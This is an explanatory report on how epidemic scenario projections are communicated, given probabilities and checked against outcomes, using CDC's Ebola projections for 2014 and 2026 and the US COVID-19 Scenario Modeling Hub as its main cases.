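Weekly deaths were falling at the time, which a cumulative chart cannot show, so Padilla and colleagues ran a second experiment when deaths were rising in California and fairly flat in New York. Across the two experiments, cumulative charts consistently raised perceived risk, while weekly charts had mixed effects. Charts with six or more models also raised perceived risk more than the other forecast formats. Showing many separate curves, as New Zealand's modellers did, might therefore alarm readers more than a shaded band would. However, the experiments tested forecasts from different models, not repeated runs of one model.

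The bars in CDC's Ebola chart also show cumulative cases, counted from the original animal infection. Each total therefore includes cases that occurred before the isolation programme began, which it could not have prevented.

### How readers understand "likely", "could" and the middle option

Official guidelines for describing uncertainty generally reserve "likely" for probabilities above about 55% to 66%. But in six studies with 2,228 people, reported in *What is a “likely” amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) found that participants shown probability distributions over a range of numbers called outcomes near the centre "likely" even when the probability was low. Participants then overestimated the chance that those outcomes would happen.

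In the first of these studies, some participants saw a bell-shaped curve of a road's possible costs. They gave a "likely" range about £46 million wide, covering roughly half of the distribution. Other participants gave a "most likely" range of almost the same width. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen) also reports that people prefer to predict central values and overestimate their likelihood.

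The same habit could affect a reader who sees three efficacy scenarios. The reader may think the optimistic one is the most likely because it is in the middle, although nobody has given it a probability. In CDC's report, the two middle levels of isolation were 50% and 70%, but Pillai thought the true figure was at the lower end. The road-cost participants saw a distribution with a peak, so the error might be larger or smaller with scenarios that have no distribution.

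"Possible" has the opposite problem, because people use it for extremes. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) found this pattern with several kinds of quantity in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*. In a related experiment that Teigen and colleagues describe, batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and participants thought "possible" fitted 3.5 hours best. Readers may not realise that the value is an extreme. Teigen and Filkukova (2013) report in *Can > Will* that predictions of what can happen are extreme, but people believe them to be probable.

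A worst-case headline such as "The outbreak could reach 20,000 cases" is true of a scenario in which 65% of simulations reach that total and of one in which only 1% do. Adding the percentage solves most of this problem. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested words, numbers and both together on 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, led to better agreement about the intended probability than words alone, and helped people distinguish low probabilities from high ones.

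CDC's labels for isolation follow this advice, since each pairs a word with a percentage. But a reader still can't tell from "extremely high (95%)" that the modellers chose it as a bound, or from "high (70%)" whether the figure is a goal, a forecast or an input.

### What health agencies ask for

The most direct evidence about what US agencies want comes from the redesign of the Scenario Modeling Hub's website. Chen, Dave and colleagues (2026), in *Design as an Ingredient*, held three rounds of online focus groups with public health officials between January and July 2025. The 19 participants in the first round wanted clear information about data and methods, and projections specific to their area that they could act on.

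In the second round, 16 officials commented on the Hub's existing charts and on sketches of new ones. They preferred simple charts with plenty of context, such as epidemic curves and case counts, and wanted to compare possible interventions. In the third round, nine officials tried rough prototypes. They supported comparing several scenarios and putting the main conclusions next to the charts. They also wanted optional learning materials instead of a compulsory introduction to the site.

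By these standards, CDC's Ebola report compared interventions well, but it gave a single total for the whole outbreak, so a provincial official could not have used it to decide how many beds a town needed. However, Chen and colleagues' findings come from small groups and describe preferences, and officials can misread a chart they like.

Preferences also differ between countries. Some teams that Hadley and colleagues interviewed stopped presenting case counts because the counts depended so heavily on testing, whereas the US officials asked for them. Document length matters too. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, a 2026 international study of forecasts, found that 39% of 123 survey respondents had received forecasts as scientific papers. Respondents received papers more often than they preferred them, but received graphs and policy briefs less often than they preferred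 them.

*Visualizing epidemiological models for policy* (Hadley, Holliman and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a chart before publication, for example by measuring how quickly people can read it and how accurately they remember it. A modeller could quickly test a chart of an efficacy scenario by showing it to a few officials from another department and asking them what the 65% is a percentage of. If they answer "scenarios", the chart or its caption needs more work.

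### Whether to give the scenarios probabilities

Mooring and colleagues gave probabilities for the outcomes within each scenario but not for the scenarios themselves. Omitting the scenario probabilities makes sense when the scenarios differ in something officials control. The chance of isolating 70% of patients depends on how much money and staff officials provide, and the report was meant to influence that decision. A published estimate that 70% was unlikely might have discouraged the spending needed to achieve it.

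The case for adding probabilities is that readers will supply their own if modellers don't. Gounder's 65% chance "at current isolation levels" assumes that isolation was definitely 20%. If the true level had been equally likely to be 20% or 50%, the chance of at least 20,000 cases would have been (65% + 17%) / 2 = 41%, still assuming 50 deaths. CDC's experts were better placed than journalists to estimate the probability of each level, even roughly.

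CDC's *Scenario assessment* of a Marburg virus outbreak in Ethiopia describes three possible outcomes: fewer than 30 cases, 30 to 100, and more than 100. As of 22 December 2025, the agency considered the first the most likely, with "low confidence". It also modelled the probability of each outcome under stronger and weaker surveillance programmes. In the stronger programme, community surveillance was better and contact tracing had a 95% chance of finding an infection missed by other means, compared with 50% in the weaker one.

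CDC's *Scenario Assessment* for a 2025 Ebola outbreak in Uganda also sets out three scenarios. CDC's training slides, *Scenario Assessments-Example* (2026), recommend choosing the current scenario based on past outbreaks, present conditions and expert judgement, and noting what remains uncertain.

Naming a most likely scenario is easier when the scenarios are outcomes, as they were for Marburg, than when they are levels of effort, as they were for Ebola. But CDC could have used both approaches by showing a bar for each level of isolation and stating in writing which level it thought responders were achieving, as Pillai did aloud.

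CDC tried a compromise during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* (2020) contains four scenarios based on lower and upper bounds and a fifth labelled "current best estimate". CDC gave none of them a probability and described them as "not predictions". The scenarios also exclude interventions, so modellers had to add those themselves. The table gives some values from the September 2020 version, with the control threshold that each R0 implies.

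| | Scenarios 1 and 2 | Scenarios 3 and 4 | Scenario 5: best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| E needed for control | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Share of infections without symptoms | 10% or 70% | 10% or 70% | 40% |

A best estimate gives planners a starting point and discourages them from averaging the bounds, which would give an R0 of 3. It can also look better supported than it is. The 40% is the midpoint between 10% and 70%, although CDC noted that it agreed with a published review. The bounds were uncertain too. CDC's notes cite R0 estimates of 5.7 for Wuhan and 4.0 to 7.1 for eight European countries and the United States, all at or above the "upper bound" of 4.0.

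Emergency planners in the UK use a "reasonable worst case", the worst version of a risk that they still consider plausible. A single demanding scenario makes it easier to decide how many beds or masks to buy. But deciding what is reasonable requires a judgement about probability, even if nobody writes down a number. In the invented outbreak, raising R0 from 2.5 to 3.06 nearly triples the conservative total, so a planner can't choose a reasonable worst case without considering how likely the higher R0 is. Once the figure is published, people may also mistake an extreme possibility for a probable one, as Teigen and Filkukova found.

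If scenarios differ in an unknown that officials can't control, such as the number of deaths by 24 May, modellers should give them at least rough weights when there is evidence to do so. The DRC's reports provided some. Modellers should leave scenarios unweighted when the difference is a decision, such as how many isolation teams to fund. Isolation involves both an unknown and a decision, so the most useful addition is an estimate of its current level, with a range and the name of whoever made the judgement.

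### What every published set should state

- The dates covered, and whether the totals include cases from before the intervention or infections that nobody detects.
- The efficacy, reach and delay assumed in each scenario, with the source of each value.
- Which scenarios are bounds and which are plausible results of a real programme.
- What else varies between the scenarios, and what stays fixed.
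- The number of simulations per scenario, and the share that passed each cutoff, with the same cutoffs throughout.
- The baseline for any figure described as "cases averted".
- Where current conditions seem to lie within the range, who made that judgement and on what date.
- Whether the scenarios have probabilities. If they don't, a note that the middle one is not the expected one.
- What the model leaves out, and whether each omission probably makes the projected case counts too high or too low.

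## Checking scenario projections against what happened

A scenario projection can miss the eventual case count because its assumptions did not come true or because the model was wrong. The two errors can also cancel out, so a close match doesn't prove that the model is good.

Suppose that after 90 days of the invented outbreak there were 9,000 new cases, and hospital records show that health workers isolated 60% of cases and prevented 75% of each isolated patient's transmission. E was therefore 45%. The closest scenario is the optimistic one, which used an E of 49% and projected about 6,100 cases, 2,900 too few. Rerunning the model with an E of 45% gives about 8,400 cases. The wrong value of E therefore accounts for about 2,300 of the shortfall, and error in the model itself accounts for the other 600.

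A gap of only four percentage points in E caused four-fifths of the error. An evaluator who only compared 6,100 with 9,000 would blame the model for all of it. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) suggest that a rerun like this may be a better way to judge a model. A rerun works only if someone measured what the intervention achieved and the modellers can still run the original model.

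A projection can also change the outcome. If officials read the conservative scenario and open more isolation wards, E rises and cases fall, so the projection looks too high partly because officials acted on it. Rerunning the model with the higher E can still test the model, but it can't show what officials would have done without the projection.

### Scoring the closest scenario

Rerunning several models for every state and week is a lot of work, so evaluators more often pick the scenario whose assumptions came closest to what happened and score it as if it were a forecast. For a vaccination programme, they would pick the scenario whose assumed uptake was closest to actual uptake, then compare its projected hospital admissions with the real ones.

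*Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) raises two objections to this method. First, nobody has established how close a scenario must be to what happened for a fair comparison, and a strict rule may leave no scenarios to score. Second, the error in the chosen scenario may differ from the error in the others. In the invented outbreak, a good result for the optimistic set wouldn't show that the model is right about the ideal set, because nobody has seen what happens when E is 72%.

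Once evaluators have chosen a scenario, they can check its interval coverage, which is the share of observations that fall inside the projected range. A 95% interval should contain about 95% of them. Coverage alone rewards vagueness, since an interval from zero to the whole population always contains the answer. The interval score therefore adds a penalty for width:

score = (u - l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the observation falls outside the interval).

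Here l and u are the lower and upper limits, and α is the probability outside the interval (0.05 for a 95% interval). A lower score is better. Suppose one modeller's 95% interval is 8,000 to 15,000 cases and another's is 6,000 to 18,000. If 12,000 cases occur, the first scores 7,000 and the second 12,000, so the narrower interval scores better. If 16,000 occur, the first scores 7,000 + 40 × 1,000 = 47,000, and the second still scores 12,000. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the scores for several intervals with the error of the median.

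A score also needs a baseline, because some periods are much easier to project than others. The simplest baseline assumes that cases will stay at their current level. A complicated model that can't beat this baseline hasn't improved the prediction, although it may still be useful for comparing interventions.

### How accurate was the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub?

Howerton and colleagues applied these methods to 14 public rounds of the Hub's projections, made between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks, nationally and by state.

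They first checked whether the true value of each unknown fell between the two values the scenarios assumed, which they call bracketing. If the scenarios assumed vaccine coverage of 70% and 80%, for example, actual coverage of 76% would count as bracketed. They could check 19 of the 28 unknowns and interventions that defined the scenarios, and the scenarios bracketed 14 of those. They could not check the assumptions about social distancing and similar measures because they found no data that matched what the scenarios specified. Modellers of isolation or masks are likely to have the same difficulty, since records of adherence are usually worse than records of doses given.

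New variants were a bigger problem for the scenarios than wrong assumptions about vaccine coverage. In seven of the 14 rounds, an unanticipated variant became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection period. Howerton and colleagues excluded the weeks after this happened, then kept only the scenario or scenarios closest to events. This left 31% of all scenario-week combinations.

The Hub's combined projection did much better than the typical model within it. The Hub combined the models using a trimmed linear opinion pool, which drops the highest and lowest probabilities for each possible number of cases and averages the rest. The table gives the share of observations that fell inside the 95% intervals.

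| | Combined projection | Median individual model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

Coverage was 79%, so observations fell outside the interval about four times as often as they should have. The paper's abstract describes this as near target levels, which is too favorable. The individual models did far worse. Most published efficacy scenarios, including CDC's for the 2026 Ebola outbreak, come from a single model, so their stated ranges may be much too narrow even when the assumptions are right.

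The next table compares the combined projection's WIS with two baselines. A ratio below 1 means that the Hub did better.

| | Compared with no change in cases | Compared with a four-week forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 0.42 | 2.04 |

The Hub beat the no-change baseline by 39% to 58% overall, but its ratio for cases in individual rounds ranged from 0.14 to 3.33, so in at least one round it did much worse than assuming no change. The four-week forecasts did better than the Hub, as expected, because the forecasters had more recent data for most of the period. But a four-week forecast comes too late for an official who has to plan six months ahead. The Hub also had an advantage that the forecasters did not, because its closest scenario was chosen afterwards.

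Changes of direction were the hardest to project. Howerton and colleagues classed each week as increasing, flat or decreasing. The Hub's median projection matched the observed class 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing and 34% for assuming that the current trend would continue. The Hub correctly identified only 24% of the increases, the periods when officials most need warning, and projected a decrease for another 23%.

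### Good assumptions and bad projections

If wrong assumptions were the main source of error, the scenarios whose assumptions were closest to what happened should have scored best. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons, which suggests that the Hub's projections were sometimes accurate despite wrong assumptions. Individual rounds also show that accurate assumptions and accurate projections were only loosely connected.

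| Round | Assumptions | Projections |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 (Delta variant) | Bracketed the variant's transmissibility | Missed the timing and size of the wave |
| 11 and 12 (Omicron variant) | Bracketed transmissibility and severity | Followed weekly counts and trends well |
| 13 | Bracketed the loss of immunity over time | Poor, and worse further ahead |
| 16 | Assumed too much booster vaccination in both scenarios | Scored well, but less accurate on when waves would come |

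In the Delta rounds, the scenarios covered the right range for the unknown the Hub had chosen. But vaccine protection also faded unexpectedly fast, Delta differed from earlier variants in more than its transmissibility, and people changed their behaviour during a quiet early summer. Similarly, a set of efficacy scenarios might include a vaccine's true efficacy and still miss the case count because immunity wanes sooner than expected.

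Round 13 failed in a different way, with the models disagreeing substantially. Some were very sensitive to how immunity declined, even when the average duration of protection was fixed. A scenario that specifies only the average leaves each team to choose the pattern of decline, much as "50% efficacy" leaves open whether protection is leaky or all-or-nothing.

The Omicron rounds benefited from early South African data and from a three-month projection period in which fewer things varied, because the variant escaped immunity so well and behaviour was fairly stable. Good timing and quick revision may have mattered as much as the models. Loo and colleagues report that the Hub published its first Omicron projections on 31 December 2021 and replaced them with updated scenarios 11 days later.

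None of these scores measures how well the Hub compared interventions. A health agency deciding whether to recommend a booster needs to know the difference between the scenarios with and without it, which can't be observed directly because only one of them can happen. A model could project too many cases in both scenarios and still get the percentage reduction right. Howerton and colleagues leave the evaluation of these comparisons to separate studies.

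### Ensemble2: scoring all the scenarios together

*Ensemble2* (Bay, St-Onge and colleagues, 2024) pools all four scenarios instead of choosing the closest one. The Hub had already combined the models within each scenario, so the result is an ensemble of ensembles.

Each scenario has 23 quantiles for every week, such as the number that admissions have a 2.5% chance of falling below and the number they have a 2.5% chance of exceeding. For each quantile, Bay and colleagues take the median of the four scenarios, which is the average of the two middle values. If the scenarios' upper limits are 2,000, 6,000, 10,000 and 40,000 admissions, the pooled upper limit is 8,000. They then score the pooled projection like an ordinary forecast.

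In Round 12, one of the Omicron rounds, the 95% intervals from the Hub's main combination of models, pooled across scenarios, contained 94% of observations. The intervals from the six individual models, pooled in the same way, contained between 19% and 86%. Over ten rounds, the pooled projection was generally well calibrated except in Rounds 6 and 7. In those rounds, projections under even the pessimistic Delta scenarios were too low, so no choice of scenario would have made them accurate.

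Pooling the scenarios reduces accuracy only slightly. In a typical state, the pooled projection's WIS was between 2% better and 25% worse than that of the round's best scenario, which nobody could have identified in advance. In three rounds, the pooled projection scored better than all four scenarios.

For deaths, its typical WIS was only 6% to 13% better than a no-change baseline, compared with the 58% that Howerton and colleagues found. Part of the reason is that Howerton and colleagues fixed their baseline at the start of each round, while Bay and colleagues used one that forecasters updated every week.

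The method still needs some hindsight, because Bay and colleagues also left out the weeks after an unanticipated variant took over. And the median does not reflect extremes. In the example above, raising the highest limit from 40,000 to 400,000 would leave the pooled limit at 8,000. The pooled projection alone is therefore not enough for a hospital planner who needs to know about the worst scenario.

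This form of pooling is useless for three efficacy scenarios. In the invented outbreak, the optimistic set has the middle value at every quantile, so the pooled projection is the same as the optimistic projection. Averaging probabilities would work better because it would keep a third of the weight on the conservative set, but the modeller would have to justify giving the ideal set a third as well. Bay and colleagues recommend adapting their method, or averaging probabilities, when the scenarios aren't designed to bracket an uncertainty.

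Modellers could also check scenarios during an outbreak and stop using those that no longer fit the data. *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* (2026) proposes a way to adapt a combined projection as data arrive without having every team rerun its model, which takes a lot of time and computing power.

### West Africa, 2014: a failed forecast or a useful warning?

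CDC's 2014 projection for Liberia and Sierra Leone is much harder to judge, because its most famous figure was for an outcome that people were trying to prevent. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that, without further interventions or changes in behaviour, the two countries would have about 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million cases after correcting for unreported ones. They also estimated that the epidemic would start to decline once about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were less likely to infect people.

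Mooring and colleagues note that the whole West African epidemic, including Guinea, ended in 2016 with more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths. The projection of 550,000 cases, about 20 times the final count, is the fairer one to compare with it. The projection of 1.4 million is about 50 times the final count, but it includes unreported cases and the count doesn't.

The projection of 550,000 assumed that the response would not expand and that people would not change their behaviour. Neither assumption held, and the figure was never a prediction of what would happen. The projection was useful if it helped persuade governments to send more help, but we can't tell from the final count whether it did, because that depends on what those governments would have done otherwise.

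The same paper's scenario in which isolation gradually rises to 70% is a better test. In that scenario, the epidemic peaks at 1,335 new cases a day. At that rate, the two countries would have passed the final case total for all of West Africa in three weeks. Even if the peak is divided by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, they would have passed it in less than two months.

The model was probably too pessimistic about both a strong response and no response. Unless isolation improved much faster than in the strong-response scenario, either something else slowed the epidemic, such as safer burials or people avoiding the sick, or the model's growth rate was too high from the start. The projection may have been a useful warning, but an official who used it to decide how many beds to build would have built too many.

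### The 2026 outbreak in CDC's outcome bands

CDC's 2026 projections ended on 22 August. By that date, the DRC had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists. Four days later, the totals were 5,794 cases and 2,786 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

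The confirmed cases fall in the lowest of CDC's three bands, under 10,000, but the bands cover unreported cases too. The outbreak belongs in the middle band if responders confirmed fewer than 55% of cases, and in the top band, 20,000 or more, if they confirmed fewer than about 28%.

Estimates of ascertainment from early in the outbreak differ widely. ECDC cites one from Imperial College London for mid-May and another from Epiforecasts for 13 June. The table applies both to the count for 22 August.

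| Assumption | True infections per reported case | Implied total on 22 August | CDC's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case confirmed | 1 | 5,500 | Lowest |
| Imperial, mid-May | 1.2 to 2.4 | 6,600 to 13,200 | Lowest or middle |
| Epiforecasts, 13 June | 3.0 to 10.2 | 16,500 to 56,200 | Middle or top |

Reporting may have improved or deteriorated by August, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates. The highest, 56,200 infections, is hard to believe. Epiforecasts put the fatality rate between 28% and 61%, and even the lower rate would eventually mean about 15,700 deaths. Responders would have had to miss about five in six of those deaths, less those still to come among recent infections.

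The outbreak seems to support different scenarios depending on which band it is placed in. If 50 people had died by 24 May, 94% of simulations with 70% isolation ended in the lowest band, compared with 15% of those with 20% isolation, so an outcome in that band is about six times as likely under high isolation. For the middle band the shares are 5% and 20%, so an outcome in that band is four times as likely under poor isolation. Nobody can use the case count to tell which scenario came closer without knowing how many cases went unreported.

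Deaths are a firmer check, because any missed deaths would only raise the total. The 2,642 confirmed deaths were already above 2,000, the boundary between CDC's lowest and middle bands for deaths. Assuming 70% isolation and 50 deaths by 24 May, 10% of simulations reached 2,000 deaths, rising to 27% with 100 deaths by that date. Either the outbreak was larger at the start than the lowest assumption, or responders isolated fewer than 70% of patients, or this was one of the few outbreaks that would reach 2,000 deaths even under those assumptions.

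### How many patients did responders isolate?

CDC's later report on the response, *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), contains no new projection but helps narrow the range. It lists the share of patients isolated within 24 hours as unavailable, but reports that 59% of confirmed deaths in the three weeks to 21 August happened outside treatment units.

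That figure gives a rough upper limit on the share of patients isolated. About 48% of confirmed patients had died. If 41% of them died in a treatment unit, and if every survivor was isolated, the share isolated would be 52% + (0.48 × 41%), or about 72%. The true share was almost certainly lower, because some survivors must have stayed at home and untested patients are less likely to have entered a unit. CDC also assumed that patients arrived two days after symptoms began, and many probably arrived later. This evidence rules out CDC's 95% scenario, in which ECDC reports that every simulation stayed below 10,000 cases, and makes the 70% scenario very unlikely.

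The lower end is less clear, partly because the report is inconsistent. Its text gives 15% to 20% as the share of new cases who were already known contacts, last reported on 12 July. A note to its table gives the same figure and date for the share of patients isolated promptly. If the note is right, isolation was close to CDC's "poor" scenario, as Pillai had suspected in June. If the text is right, tracers were missing most chains of transmission. That would make it difficult to isolate a high share of patients promptly, but the figure doesn't measure how many were isolated.

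If isolation was about 20% and 50 people had died by 24 May, CDC's model gave a 65% chance of at least 20,000 cases. A true total below 10,000 would then be lower than the totals in 85% of the simulations. That would be some evidence that the projection was too high, but an event with a 15% chance isn't rare, and a single outbreak can't show whether a probability of 65% was right. The Hub's evaluators had data from hundreds of weeks and dozens of states, but all of it came from one pandemic in one country.

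### Was the R0 too high?

ECDC questioned CDC's R0 of 2.51, given the earlier estimate of 1.37, and pointed out that CDC had left out people's own precautions, such as avoiding the sick. Mooring and colleagues had acknowledged this omission themselves. They attributed the high chance of a large outbreak mainly to how large the outbreak already was when it was confirmed, and found no evidence that its R0 was unusually large.

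The trend in confirmed cases supports ECDC's concern. According to WHO, the DRC had confirmed 7,890 cases by 23 September and 11,613 by 17 November (WHO, 2026). The table starts from the count of just over 1,000 on 24 June.

| Period | New confirmed cases | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June to 22 August | About 4,500 | 76 |
| 22 August to 23 September | 2,376 | 74 |
| 23 September to 17 November | 3,723 | 68 |

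The confirmed count rose by about 70 a day for nearly five months, as happens when Re is close to 1. In CDC's model, an outbreak with an Re well above 1 grows faster and faster. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* had already found slowing growth in the situation reports up to mid-July. The later reports matched one of its scenarios, which assumed a constant number of new cases.

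Several explanations fit a flat count. With the two-day delay CDC assumed, holding Re at 1 through isolation alone would require isolating about 68% of patients if R0 was 2.51, but only about 30% if R0 was 1.37. The evidence from treatment units makes 30% more believable. But R0 could have been 2.51 with 30% isolation if safe burials and people's own precautions cut the remaining transmission by about 46%. In that case, CDC had the right R0 but erred by leaving those changes out of its model.

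The count might also be flat because testing could not keep up. In August, laboratories tested only 72% of the alerts responders had validated, and 24% of tests were positive. If testing is limited, confirmed cases can level off while infections keep rising. Confirmed deaths were also steady, at about 36 a day from late August to late September and 34 a day from then until mid-November, but they depend on testing too. WHO reported that 452 of the 720 deaths (63%) in the three weeks to 17 November occurred outside treatment centres, so there is little sign that isolation had improved since August.

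ECDC's objection is plausible but unproven. Epiforecasts' range for R0 includes both values, and the case counts alone can't distinguish a less contagious virus from a more cautious population. Under either explanation, an official in June had reason to consider the upper part of CDC's range less likely than the published percentages suggested.

### Was CDC's projection better than a simple guess?

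On 2 June, three days before CDC published its scenarios, the DRC had 363 confirmed cases, an average of about 20 a day since it declared the outbreak 18 days earlier. At that rate, it would have had about 2,000 confirmed cases by 22 August, little more than a third of the actual 5,514.

If the confirmed count was complete, CDC's scenario with 20% isolation projected too many cases. Most of its simulations had at least 20,000 cases, more than 3.6 times the confirmed count, so the simple guess was closer. But if responders confirmed only a third of cases, the true total was about 16,500, not far below 20,000. The simple guess would then be too low by a factor of 2.8, because it projects only confirmed cases.

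A baseline drawn from earlier outbreaks of the same virus would have been far less accurate. *The First 100 Days of Five Ebola Outbreaks* reports that the outbreaks of 2007 and 2012 each had fewer than 50 cases in their first 100 days and ended with 131 and 62 cases respectively. West Africa had 759 cases in the equivalent period of 2014. Mooring and colleagues warned that with little isolation the 2026 outbreak could become the second largest Ebola outbreak on record within three months. Kabasele and colleagues confirm that it had done so by 21 August, although passing the 2018–20 outbreak took only about 3,500 cases, far fewer than the 20,000 in the headlines.

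The fairest check would be to rerun CDC's model with the isolation that responders achieved and a better estimate of deaths by 24 May, as in the invented example. If the rerun still gave far more cases than occurred, the model's R0 or its omission of precautions would explain the excess. This check would require a weekly record of how many patients were isolated and how long after symptoms began, and surveys to find unreported infections. At the end of August, Kabasele and colleagues still listed the isolation record as a gap in the data.
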